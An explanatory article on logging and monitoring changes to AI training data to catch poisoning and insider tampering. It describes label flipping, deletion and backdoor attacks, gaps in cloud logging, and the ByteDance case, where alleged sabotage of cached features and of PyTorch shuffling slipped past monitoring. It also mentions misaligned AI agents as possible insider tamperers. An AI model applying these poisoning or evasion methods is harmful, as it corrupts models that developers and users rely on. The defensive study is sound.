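# Logging and monitoring changes to training data to detect poisoning and insider tampering

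## How training data gets changed and what a log can show

Logging and monitoring training data means recording who changes the data an AI model learns from and searching those records for signs of tampering. Companies have long kept such records for their databases and source code. They matter for training data because a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules, so anyone who can change the examples can change what the model does. Nobody can then find the change by reading the finished model the way a programmer reads code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) stresses this difficulty in its account of how attackers might compromise advanced AI systems.

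Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants or performs worse. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Many parties handle data before a model learns from it, so whether a log helps against poisoning depends a good deal on where the change happens.

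### One example on its way to the model

Suppose a company trains a filter that sorts e-mail into phishing and legitimate. A customer forwards the company a message that imitates one from her bank. The data pipeline is the series of steps that collect, clean, label and store that message, then feed it to the model during training.

At collection, outsiders control the text. The sender wrote all of it, and any customer can forward anything. Chatbot developers accept the same risk when they train on conversations that users contribute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes contributors who submit finished transcripts, and so control both the questions and the answers, from those who talk to the company's own chatbot and control only the questions.

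Next, a cleaning script strips the signature from the message and discards duplicates. The script runs under a service account, an identity used by a program rather than a person. Somebody who can edit the script can alter or drop thousands of messages by changing one line, without opening a data file. The data store's log will then show only the script's usual writes, and the edit will appear in the code's history.

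An annotator, perhaps at an outside contractor, reads the message and marks it "phishing". Some developers use an automatic rule instead, which lets whoever controls the rule decide the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anti-virus signatures label files that anyone, including an attacker, can submit to a shared platform.

The labelled message now goes into a file in the company's cloud storage, where more people and programs can edit it. Data engineers, administrators, scheduled programs and AI agents may all have write permission. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and allied agencies, makes the developer responsible for protecting data against insiders and network intruders from the moment it is ingested. It also recommends saving any lasting change to a record, even cropping an image, as a new entry with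 a note of what changed.

Training machines read the same files many times, so the company copies them to a cache on faster disks nearby. Editing the cached copy doesn't change the original, so an investigator who later inspects the main store would see only the unedited files, even though the model learned from the edited ones.

The training job comes last and reads a list of files to load. A person who edits the list can swap in an old version of the data or leave a file out. According to NSA, the job should verify the database's certificate when it opens the data, and if the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for modifications.

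### The forms of poisoning

The simplest way to poison training data is to change labels. For example, if someone marks 500 phishing messages as legitimate, a filter trained on them learns to let similar messages through. NIST notes that an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general may have to corrupt a large share of the labels. Several wrongly labelled samples can be enough to cause one particular mistake.

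Attackers can also add records. In an early experiment that NIST describes, researchers wrote spam messages padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail. A spam filter trained on them began to block ordinary mail. The padded messages were spam, so a reviewer checking their labels would have found no errors.

Altering a record means changing its content but not its label. In the phishing filter, an attacker might reword messages that annotators correctly marked as legitimate until they resemble the mail he plans to send. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned record agrees with its label, whether the attacker added the record or altered it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, points out that such attacks pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

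Deletion leaves no bad record behind. If someone removes every message that imitates one bank, the filter has no examples of that imitation to learn from, and all the remaining data is genuine. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses only omissions to try to make a model misclassify one chosen test item. It succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the learning system, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

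A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. An attacker can plant one with any of the edits above that leave suitable examples in the data. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. For the e-mail filter, the trigger could be an odd reference number in 200 phishing messages marked "legitimate". *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model can keep its accuracy on clean data, so the filter might score as well as before on ordinary mail. The attacker may not need many examples either. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

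According to NIST, poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in standard accuracy figures, whereas targeted poisoning is very hard to defend against. Tests of the finished model are therefore weakest against the attacks a careful adversary would choose, which is the main argument for monitoring the data and the people and programs that handle it.

### Insiders, intruders and outsiders

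An insider here is any person or program with legitimate access to the organisation's systems, including an AI agent that edits datasets under its own service account. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, among the likely attackers. The internet security company Cloudflare writes in its guide *What is AI data poisoning?* that insider attacks are harder to detect and stop than attacks by third parties without authorised access.

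Many people can hold such access. In a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in late 2026, people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls. That report concerns reading, not editing, but ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern in 2024 who it said had interfered with training.

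An intruder uses someone else's access, for instance with a stolen password. In the same Reuters report, the security firm Hacktron AI claimed that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. When an intruder uses an employee's account, the log will generally show that employee's name.

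An outsider can alter data at its public source and wait for the developer's collection program to fetch it, without ever entering the developer's systems. For example, some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the images they host. The NSA says an effective attack can cost as little as $60. Outsiders can also plant data through comment sections, a method that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines. The developer's log records an ordinary download in both cases.

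### Checking the data and checking the actions

Content checks examine the data itself. A program looks for outliers, near-duplicates or labels that do not fit the text, or a person reads a sample. Activity monitoring examines what people and programs do with the data. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar distinction between data auditing and infrastructure security, but they count records of where data came from as part of data auditing.

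Suppose an insider wants the phishing filter to pass mail that imitates one bank. He can delete the 300 training messages that show such imitations. The remaining messages are all genuine and correctly labelled, so checking their content would reveal no problem, but the log would contain 300 deletions by an account that had never deleted anything in that folder.

Now suppose the attacker is an outsider. He submits 300 fake bank messages through the form customers use to report wrongly blocked mail, and the company's software uses the customer's report as the label. The log contains nothing unusual, since the collection program wrote the messages to storage as it does every night. A reviewer who opened a few of them would see phishing mail marked as legitimate.

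Content checks do worse as the poison gets rarer and more plausible. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. Furukawa and Oprea tested several filters against an attack designed to make a model leak other contributors' questions. Their default set-up mixed 100 poisoned records into 5,040 harmless ones, and the best filter missed most of the poison. Cruder poison would presumably be easier to find. Activity monitoring does not depend on how convincing the new data looks, because a deletion or an overwrite leaves the same kind of log entry regardless. However, it helps only when the attacker has to do something that legitimate users do not routinely do.

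### From a log entry to an alert

An event is one recorded action, such as a write, a deletion, a label change or a change of permissions. An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that shows who did what, to which object, when and from where. This definition is slightly stricter than NIST's glossary entry, which defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. One entry might record that at 14:02 on 3 March the account anna.k, connecting from the Dublin office, replaced the file labels-117. A tamper-evident log also lets a reader detect whether its entries were later altered or deleted.

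Good logs often include a hash, a short value that is computed from a file and in practice changes whenever the file does. If the entry for labels-117 holds the hashes from before and after the replacement, an investigator can establish which version a training run used. The hashes don't show whether the new version is worse than the old one, and if someone computes a hash after the poisoning, the poisoned file will match it. Provenance is a broader record of where a dataset and every change to it came from. Under NIST's *provenance* entry, it can include the people and processes behind those changes.

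To find suspicious events, an analyst first needs a baseline, the pattern of past activity to compare new events with. For example, anna.k might replace about 20 label files on a working day. An anomaly is an event or group of events that is improbable under the baseline, such as anna.k replacing 900 label files in an hour. (Guidance on data filtering, including the NSA's, also uses "anomaly" for odd records in the data.) An anomaly isn't necessarily malicious. Anna's team may have decided that morning to relabel the whole collection, in which case the resulting alert is a false positive, meaning that a harmless event triggered it.

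How many false positives a company gets depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious before anyone considers an alert. Suppose a store records a million events a month and ten of them are malicious, a base rate of one in 100,000. A detection rule catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless events. That sounds like a good rule, but 1% of almost a million is about 10,000:

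precision = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

Precision is the share of alerts that concern malicious events. In this example, the security team would have to review about 1,100 alerts for each real one. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever attacks are rare, because even a small error rate on harmless events produces far more false alerts than true ones.

The same arithmetic applies to content checks. In Furukawa and Oprea's default set-up, about 2% of records were poisoned, far more than most developers would expect in practice. Their best filter reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of poisoned records that the filter finds. The score doesn't determine either value separately, but if they were equal, the filter would flag about 100 records, 38 poisoned and 62 harmless, and would let another 62 poisoned records through to training.

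### An account is not a person, and an action is not a motive

Even if the alert about anna.k is one of the few worth pursuing, a reliable log entry proves only that her account replaced the file. To show that Anna did it, an investigator has to rule out a stolen password, a colleague at her unlocked computer, and a script or AI agent running under her login. NSA recommends that the person who makes a revision also sign it digitally. This leaves less doubt about who made the change, because an intruder would need Anna's signing key as well as her password.

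Anna's intent is even harder to establish from the log. If she corrects 40 labels that a contractor got wrong one day and turns 40 correct labels into wrong ones on another, the log entries can be identical apart from the date and the hashes. If the company kept the old file, comparing the old and new labels would show which change did the damage, but a tired annotator can do the same damage by mistake. Evidence of purpose has to come from outside the log, such as a work ticket that asked for the change or messages in which she discussed it.

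## Which events to record in a cloud store of training data

Suppose the company that trains the phishing filter keeps two million messages in a cloud storage bucket, which is roughly a top-level folder with its own permissions. Each message is a separate file. Annotators access the messages only through a labelling tool, which writes their decisions into label files under its own service account. A version-control layer publishes numbered versions of the dataset. Each version is a list of files with their hashes, so "version 58" always refers to the same content. A nightly job trains a new filter on the latest version.

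Each part of this system keeps its own log, and an investigator usually needs several of them. If anna.k changes 40 labels, the bucket's log will show a write by the labelling tool's service account, without her name. The tool's log has her name, but it doesn't show whether a model was trained on the new labels. To find out, the investigator has to look up which dataset versions contain the new label file and which training jobs read those versions.

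### The events and what they reveal

| Event | Where the record comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New file | Storage log | Someone added messages without going through the collection program |
| Overwrite | Storage log, plus hashes from the version-control layer | Someone replaced the content of a file and kept its name |
| Deletion | Storage log | Someone removed examples and left only genuine data behind |
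| Label edit | Labelling tool | Which annotator changed which label, and from what to what |
| Change to a filter or preprocessing script | Code repository | A small edit that drops or rewrites thousands of messages |
| New dataset version | Version-control layer | Who published it and which files differ from the previous version |
| Permission change | Cloud configuration log | An account gained the right to write or delete shortly before using it |
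| New access token | Cloud configuration log, if the provider records tokens at all | A way into the data that doesn't depend on a named account |
| Change to logging settings | Cloud configuration log | Someone switched off part of the log before acting |
| Training job reads a version | The job's own record | Which models learned from an altered file |

Storage logs may not show whether a write created a new file or replaced an existing one. Amazon's storage service, S3, uses the same operation, PutObject, for both. The company can tell them apart by checking whether the previous dataset version contained a file of that name. It should also keep the old copy, because the content can't be recovered from a hash.

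For label edits, the tool should record the old label, the new label and the message concerned. One person might normally make 40 edits in a morning, but a reviewer should ask about them if they all changed "phishing" to "legitimate" on messages that imitate the same bank.

The company has to log changes to preprocessing settings as well as to the code. If the cleaning script discards messages with a junk score of 0.9 or higher and someone lowers that threshold to 0.5, the script will drop far more messages even though its code hasn't changed.

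Permission changes and logging changes are worth recording mainly because they can come just before tampering. Suppose an administrator gives a contractor's account write permission at 13:10, and at 13:15 someone excludes the label folder from the storage log. The log will have no entry for anything the account does in that folder at 13:20, so the two configuration changes may be the only evidence an investigator has.

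The training job's record shows which version of the data each model was trained on. Suppose the company discovers on 20 March that someone tampered with a label file on 3 March. The version-control layer shows that versions 58 to 74 contain the altered file, and the job records show that 17 nightly filters were trained on those versions, so the company knows which filters to withdraw. The job should log the hashes of the files it loaded, since a cached copy may differ from the published version.

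### One log record, field by field

Here is an invented record of anna.k replacing the file labels-117. It combines information from the bucket's log, the labelling tool and the version-control layer.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Server time | 2026-03-03 14:02:11 UTC | Puts events from different systems in order |
| Identity | anna.k | The account that made the decision |
| Acting through | Service account label-writer | The account that wrote the file |
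| Action | Replace object | Separates an overwrite from a new file |
| Result | Succeeded | Failed attempts can show someone testing their access |
| Object | phishing-train/labels/labels-117 | The exact file |
| Hash before | 9f2c…71e0 | Identifies the old content |
| Hash after | 41b7…c80a | Identifies the new content |
| Network address | 203.0.113.24 | Here, the Dublin office |
| Tool | Labelling tool 4.2, bulk-edit screen | Separates manual work from a script |
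| Approval reference | Ticket DATA-482 | Points to the request for the change |

The time comes from the server because a laptop's clock may be wrong, and its owner can change it. UTC has no daylight saving time, so no hour occurs twice in autumn. An analyst also needs Anna's time zone to tell whether it was evening for her.

The two identity fields prevent the confusion described above, where every annotator's work appears in the bucket's log under the labelling tool's identity. If an AI agent made the change on Anna's behalf, the record should include the agent's identity too.

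The two hashes let the company look for missing entries. The "after" hash of one record should equal the "before" hash of the next record for the same file. If the previous record for labels-117 ended with 9f2c…71e0, the sequence is intact. If it ended with any other value, someone changed the file in between and the log has no entry for it. (An attacker who can edit the log can repair the sequence, which is why the log needs protection of its own.)

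The cloud provider can't supply an approval reference, because the ticket is in the company's own system. A ticket number also doesn't prove that the change was legitimate, since an insider can cite a genuine ticket for a different change. A reviewer should therefore compare the request with the difference between the old and new files. If ticket DATA-482 was for Anna to correct 40 labels, but 65 labels differ in the new file, the reviewer should ask about the other 25.

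### What the cloud providers log by default

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, the three large cloud providers, do not keep a detailed log of operations on files in a bucket unless the customer turns it on.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides a logging service called CloudTrail, which separates management events, such as creating a bucket or changing its permissions, from data events, such as reading, writing or deleting a file. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and charges extra for them. Customers can search the last 90 days of management events for free, but AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that data events don't appear in that history. An engineer who searched it to check whether someone had deleted 300 bank messages would find no record of the deletions even if they had happened.

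Once the customer turns data events on, a bulk deletion produces one entry for the request and one for each deleted file. AWS lets customers filter out the entries for individual files. This reduces the volume but removes the detail that an investigator of a deletion attack would want most.

Google Cloud records changes to a bucket's configuration in its Admin Activity log, which customers can't disable, according to Google's *Enable data access logs on Cloud Storage*. It records reads and writes of the files themselves in separate Data Access logs, which customers must enable explicitly, according to *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that these logs are off by default because of their size. They are on by default for BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. The phishing company would therefore have a record of access from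 the start if it stored its labels in a BigQuery table, but would have to enable the logs first if it stored them in a bucket.

Google Cloud also doesn't write audit logs for resources that can be accessed without logging in. If an administrator made the bucket public, the log would show the permission change but not any anonymous access that followed.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, automatically collects metrics on a storage account's performance over time, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. These metrics can show that deletions rose on Tuesday, but not which files were deleted. To log each request, the customer has to create a diagnostic setting. The log includes successful and failed requests, and requests from authenticated and anonymous users, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs*.

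Azure sorts these entries into reads, writes and deletions, and the customer must select each category. A customer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site had a storage account whose log received reads and writes but never a deletion. A company with the same gap would not notice it until it needed the missing entries, and it would have no defence against the attack by Barash and colleagues, which works only by leaving out training data. The company could check for the gap by deleting a test file and looking for the entry in the log.

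Even a correctly configured log may have gaps. The security company Tenable's configuration check *Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service* states that Azure's Storage Analytics logs requests on a best-effort basis. An entry is therefore good evidence that a request took place, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that none did.

### Volume, cost and selection

Training jobs read far more often than people write, so reads account for most of the volume. Suppose the nightly job goes through all two million messages ten times and fetches them from the bucket each time. That makes 20 million reads a night, or 600 million in a 30-day month. In July 2026, AWS charged $0.10 per 100,000 data events:

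600,000,000 / 100,000 × $0.10 = $600 a month

Logging 100,000 writes and deletions in the same month would cost ten cents, so the company can afford to log every change even if it decides that logging every read is too expensive.

Storing and searching the log costs extra. If each entry took a little under two kilobytes, the 600 million reads would come to about a terabyte. AWS charged $768 to load a terabyte into CloudTrail Lake, its searchable log store, with the first year of storage included. A company that trains a commercial product can probably pay that. But the bill grows with the number of reads. A developer whose jobs made 100 billion reads a month would pay $100,000 a month to record them, before paying to store or search the log.

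Packing thousands of messages into each file reduces the number of reads, so the log has far fewer entries, but each entry is less informative. If someone overwrites a file of 5,000 messages, the entry doesn't show whether they changed one message or all of them. The company has to compare the old and new files to find out.

The other way is to choose which events to log. CloudTrail can filter them by operation, bucket and identity. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends logging data events for buckets that hold sensitive or business-critical data. Training data would usually count as business-critical, though a team that takes "sensitive" to mean customer records might overlook it. Tenable's *Ensure that object-level logging for write events is enabled for S3 buckets* emphasizes writes, which suits tampering detection well.

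The phishing company could sensibly log every write and deletion, plus every read except those by the training job's service account. The job's record of which version it loaded can replace log entries for its millions of individual reads. Reads by people are worth logging because an attacker planning a targeted poisoning may first study the examples he wants to counteract.

With this selection, someone who stole the training job's credentials could copy the dataset without leaving a log entry. The log would still record any changes they made to the data, because it includes writes by that account. If a team excluded the account altogether because it produces so many events, those changes would go unrecorded too.

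A large log is also hard to read. Data events can arrive at thousands a minute, and in November 2025 AWS began offering five-minute summaries of them, which customers can group by operation, resource or user (AWS, 2025). A summary by user would make an account with 300 deletions in five minutes easy to spot. AWS charges $0.03 per 100,000 events analysed, on top of the price of logging them. Investigators still need the individual entries to work out what happened within those five minutes.

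### The Microsoft token of 2020 to 2023

In June 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a link in a public code repository that belonged to Microsoft's AI research division. Users were supposed to download image-recognition models through the link, but it gave access to the entire storage account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The account also held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

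The link also let anyone who had it delete and overwrite files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have inserted malicious code into the models, because their file format allows code to run when a program loads the file. The same permission would have let the attacker edit any training data in the account.

The link was signed with a shared access signature, or SAS token, which grants access to Azure storage without a login. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its holders may do and when it expires. Someone first published this token in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, an update extended the expiry date to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

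No administrator could have found the token by looking through Azure's records. Wiz explains that when a user creates an account-wide token, the browser downloads the storage account's key and signs the token on the user's computer. Azure takes no part in the signing, so it logs no event and keeps no list of the tokens. The account appeared private throughout. A company therefore can't fill in the event table's "new access token" row directly for this kind of token. It can watch for people fetching the account key, which is needed to sign a token, but a person who already has the key can create more tokens unobserved.

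Using a token can leave a record only if the customer has turned on logging for that storage account. Logging is priced by the number of requests, so it is expensive for accounts that many people use. The entries show the signing key and the token's permissions but don't identify a person, and everyone who followed the repository's instructions used the same token.

Even so, a log would have helped to detect tampering, though not malicious reads, which would have been hard to distinguish from the many legitimate ones. Strangers had no reason to write to the account, so an overwrite through the public link would have stood out immediately. The company would have needed to keep the log for years, because the repository exposed the account for almost three. One year of entries would have covered only about the last third of that time.

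Microsoft (2023) concluded that the exposure had put no customer data or other internal services at risk. Neither company reported whether anyone had altered files in the account. Microsoft also disclosed that its own scan of public repositories had detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. This kind of mistake is a real danger when most alerts are harmless.

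Microsoft fixed the cause of that error and extended its scanning on GitHub, the site that hosted the repository, to any SAS token with excessive permissions or lifetime. It advises customers to let tokens last an hour or less, to grant only the permissions the task requires and to log how users authorise their requests. Wiz recommends another type, the user delegation token, which lasts at most seven days and is tied to its creator's identity. If an outside partner needs one folder of training data for an afternoon, following either recommendation would limit the damage from a leaked link.

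Better scanning finds tokens that someone has published, but not a token that an insider creates and keeps to himself. According to Microsoft's guidance in 2024, customers still had to turn on a diagnostic setting before they could collect log entries for individual requests. Microsoft also had problems with tokens outside the research repository. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes overly permissive tokens that could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

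### Why logging is hard in machine learning

When someone tampers with training data, the harm appears in the model, so a log of the changes doesn't show how much damage they did. Forty altered labels among two million may have no effect, or they may teach a phishing filter to let through phishing that impersonates one bank. In most software, a log of changes comes closer to showing the damage. If someone alters a bank balance, the entry shows which number is wrong, and the bank can restore it.

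*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applies an old principle of computer security to this difficulty, that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes substitute for elaborate measures to prevent one. Papernot argues that such records are particularly hard to produce for machine learning because researchers understand too little about how a model's training relates to its later behaviour. One partial remedy is to estimate which training examples led to a given prediction. If the filter passes a fake bank message and the estimate points to examples in labels-117, an investigator has reason to check the log for who edited that file, since the estimate can't identify who added the examples.

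Papernot also insists that developers choose what to log based on their security requirements. For the phishing company, one requirement might be that nobody changes a label without a ticket. The log must contain label edits and ticket numbers so that a program can search for edits without a ticket. A company that starts from whatever its tools record may be unable to check that rule, even with terabytes of logs.

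Security staff may not see the relevant records at all. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other. Yet the interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, described machine-learning environments as "illegible" to security analysts. An analyst who would recognise a strange login may not know whether it is normal for 900 label files to be replaced.

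They recommend that developers identify the high-impact activities in their systems, carry out the attacks they fear and check that they can trace the resulting events back to the attack. They also recommend sending the events to the tools that security analysts already use. The phishing company could run such a test in an afternoon by deleting 300 messages from a copy of its dataset, training on the result and asking an analyst who wasn't involved to find out what happened. The survey dates from 2020 and leaned towards security-conscious organisations, so it can't show how common the problem is now, but a company could use the test to find out whether it has the problem.

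Developers log a great deal, but mostly for other purposes. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public projects that used software libraries for matters such as privacy and fairness. They sampled 340 logging statements, the lines of code that tell a program to record something. Of these, 73.2% recorded no metric and mostly served debugging or general operation. Another 14.1% recorded training settings such as the learning rate, and 5.0% recorded model performance.

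These figures don't measure how well companies monitor access to their data, because Foalem and colleagues studied what a program writes about its own run. A cloud provider's audit log is a separate system that doesn't appear in the project's code. A debugging message can also help an investigator, for instance if it names the file the program loaded. The logging framework proposed in the 2025 study covers performance, fairness, explainability, privacy and security, but not a record of who changed the training data. Only 22 of the 2,735 developers the researchers contacted answered their survey about the framework, so the favourable replies are weak evidence of what developers in general think.

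The study does suggest an easy improvement. Many projects already record their training settings so that someone can repeat the run later, which also requires the same data. Adding the dataset version and its hash to that record would take a line or two of code. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how to govern machine-learning systems, argues more broadly for collecting evidence during training rather than relying on inspections of the finished model. For example, a training job can record the dataset version as it loads the files, but a month later, after the company has replaced some files and cleared the cache, nobody may be able to work out which ones it used.

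## Insider tampering with model training at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. Tian had worked for three years on the team that develops technology for ByteDance's commercial business. He admits to stopping another intern's programs. Former colleagues accuse him of months of hidden sabotage, including damage to an image model's training inputs. The case can help in deciding what to log, because the press has reported how the team searched for the cause and what it found. But most of the detail comes from one side of the dispute, and no court is known to have confirmed it.

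### Four accounts of the case

ByteDance commented publicly on 19 October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, and confirmed the dismissal (Fortune, 2024). In a translation published by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but had not affected commercial products or ByteDance's large models. According to the South China Morning Post, it also rejected claims that the disruption involved more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) and cost tens of millions of dollars. In an internal notice on 5 November, the company alleged that Tian had tampered with code between June and July because he was dissatisfied with the allocation of resources, according to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

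Tian gave his own account on a podcast released on 12 October 2026, days after news that investors had put almost $30 million into his start-up. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, compares his account with the other versions. Tian said a new intern had been taking other people's computing time and shutting down their programs, and the team's leader had not solved the problem. Tian said he had a GPT model write a program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs. He called this wrong but denied poisoning anything.

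Former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters less than 13 hours after the podcast, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅. Five people vouched for the statement by name. The fourth account is a Beijing court's judgment, which is known only from press reports and Tian's comments on it.

| | ByteDance's notices | Tian in 2026 | Former colleagues | Court of first instance |
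|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 | Not public |
| Conduct | Writing and altering code to attack training | About five manual interventions | Hidden changes to model files, software libraries and running programs | Breach of contract |
| Work affected | A research project | One other intern's experiments | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku | Not public |
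| Motive | Dissatisfaction with resource allocation | Defending colleagues against the other intern | A shortage of GPUs for his own project | Not public |

Each account has weaknesses. ByteDance was suing Tian and had reasons to play down the damage to its products. Tian's version has apparently changed. According to TechNode, ByteDance said in 2024 that he had repeatedly denied involvement, but on the podcast he said he had never denied his conduct. His admission of about five interventions is credible because it counts against him, but it doesn't rule out more.

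The colleagues describe themselves as victims. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, checked the three witnesses whose names it had at the time and found that two had been interns at ByteDance. It describes the third as head of data for Goku, the company's video model. *Goku* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the paper presenting the model, lists all three as authors. The witnesses were therefore in a position to know about the training failures, though they could still be wrong about the cause. Phoenix received no response from Tian or ByteDance to the new claims.

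The press often calls the case "poisoning", a word Tian rejects. Damaging the inputs a model learns from is data poisoning, even if the only aim is to make the model worse, but stopping a program is not, because it leaves the training data unchanged. So whether the word fits depends largely on what happened to LlamaGen in March.

### The image model that failed to learn

LlamaGen was a research project on image generation, led by an intern and using fewer than 100 GPUs. Before a model can learn to generate images from written descriptions, a separate language model must convert each description into a list of numbers, called text features. Because the descriptions don't change, researchers can compute the features once, cache them and reuse them throughout training.

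The colleagues allege that Tian damaged these features. According to Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), a retelling of their statement, he mixed random noise into the cached features and then restored their overall numerical size. In the versions by 字母榜 and 虎嗅, he added the noise to the language model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it converts text. Either way, LlamaGen would have received features that no longer matched the descriptions.

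According to Z Finance, automatic monitoring looked for features of the wrong shape, numerical overflow and sudden jumps in size. It found none of these, and the usual summary statistics remained normal. A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose the features for "a red car" are just two numbers, 3 and −4. Their average is −0.5, and their length, a common measure of overall size, is

√(3² + (−4)²) = 5

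Now swap the two numbers. The average, the spread and the length stay exactly the same. But cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions, gives a very different picture:

(3 × (−4) + (−4) × 3) / (5 × 5) = −0.96

The new list points in almost the opposite direction, so the image model would learn to associate pictures of red cars with the wrong features. The colleagues allege added noise rather than swapped numbers, but the statistics fail in both cases because each reduces a long list to a single figure that many lists with different meanings share.

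The damage would therefore have caused no error message, and training would have run as usual but produced bad images. Z Finance reports that LlamaGen's lead researcher spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking the shared storage for faults. He then downloaded a fresh copy of the language model's weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and training recovered. Nobody worked out at the time what had been wrong with the old copy.

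### Why the team looked for faults

In April 2024, ByteDance started Goku, a video project with many more people and GPUs. The colleagues say that Tian's attacks shifted to it between May and July. At first, Goku's training stopped every day or two. Later, it rarely ran for two or three hours without trouble, and the loss (the model's error during training) often jumped so sharply that the experiments became useless.

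Broken training runs are common in large projects. As 虎嗅 points out, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. Goku's cluster was smaller. Z Finance describes about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs between them. If there were 800 GPUs and each failed as often as Meta's, the expected number of interruptions would be

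419 / 54 × 800 / 16,384 ≈ 0.38 a day

That is about one every two and a half days, close to what the team reportedly saw at the start. An interruption every two and a half hours would be about 25 times the expected rate. The comparison is rough, because a new project has more software bugs than Meta's run had, but it suggests that the team had little reason to suspect sabotage from the early failures. The later rate should have worried anyone, though a serious bug could explain it as well as an attacker could.

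The pattern of the failures also suggested faulty equipment. According to Z Finance, one machine out of a hundred would produce absurd values while the other 99 ran smoothly, yet it worked when engineers isolated and tested it. If one process stopped without warning, hundreds of GPUs could sit idle. As 凤凰网科技 explains, irregular failures make repairs hard to judge. When training recovered after a change, the team couldn't tell whether the change had fixed the problem or the problem had only stopped temporarily.

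Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over their findings. The colleagues allege that Tian attended these meetings, belonged to the chat group where the team discussed its suspicions, and changed his code to avoid the checks the engineers planned next. If so, the team prolonged the investigation by sharing it with everyone who had access to the cluster. A company that can't rule out sabotage could give one or two people outside the project a separate copy of the logs to examine, without announcing what they are looking for.

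### What the team found on 30 and 31 July

On the morning of 30 July 2024, an engineer inspected the software on a machine that had repeatedly caused trouble. He found that someone had altered its copy of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. The altered part controls which training examples each process receives.

Normally, every process shuffles the list of examples the same way and then takes its own share, so together they cover the whole list once. The altered version made the processes shuffle differently. Suppose two processes shuffle 1,000 examples independently and each takes half. On average, 250 examples go to both processes, 250 go to neither, and 500 go to only one. As the number of processes grows, the share of examples that the model misses in one pass approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

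That estimate assumes that every process used the altered version, which is uncertain. Even so, the altered library would change what the model learned from without any edit to a data file, as an edited cleaning script would. The order would also change with every run, so engineers couldn't repeat a failed run exactly to find the cause.

The team checked the machine's login records and found that, apart from its owners, only Tian's account had logged in during the relevant period. When the team's leader asked him why, Tian reportedly said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no evidence more direct than the login and set the matter aside for the day.

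On 31 July another colleague found a collection of scripts in Tian's personal folder. According to 字母榜, everyone involved in the search stopped other work to analyse the scripts and compare them with the previous months' failures. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian. He said on the podcast that the company soon withdrew his access, and that he apologised at a large internal video meeting at the end of July.

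### What the login record proves

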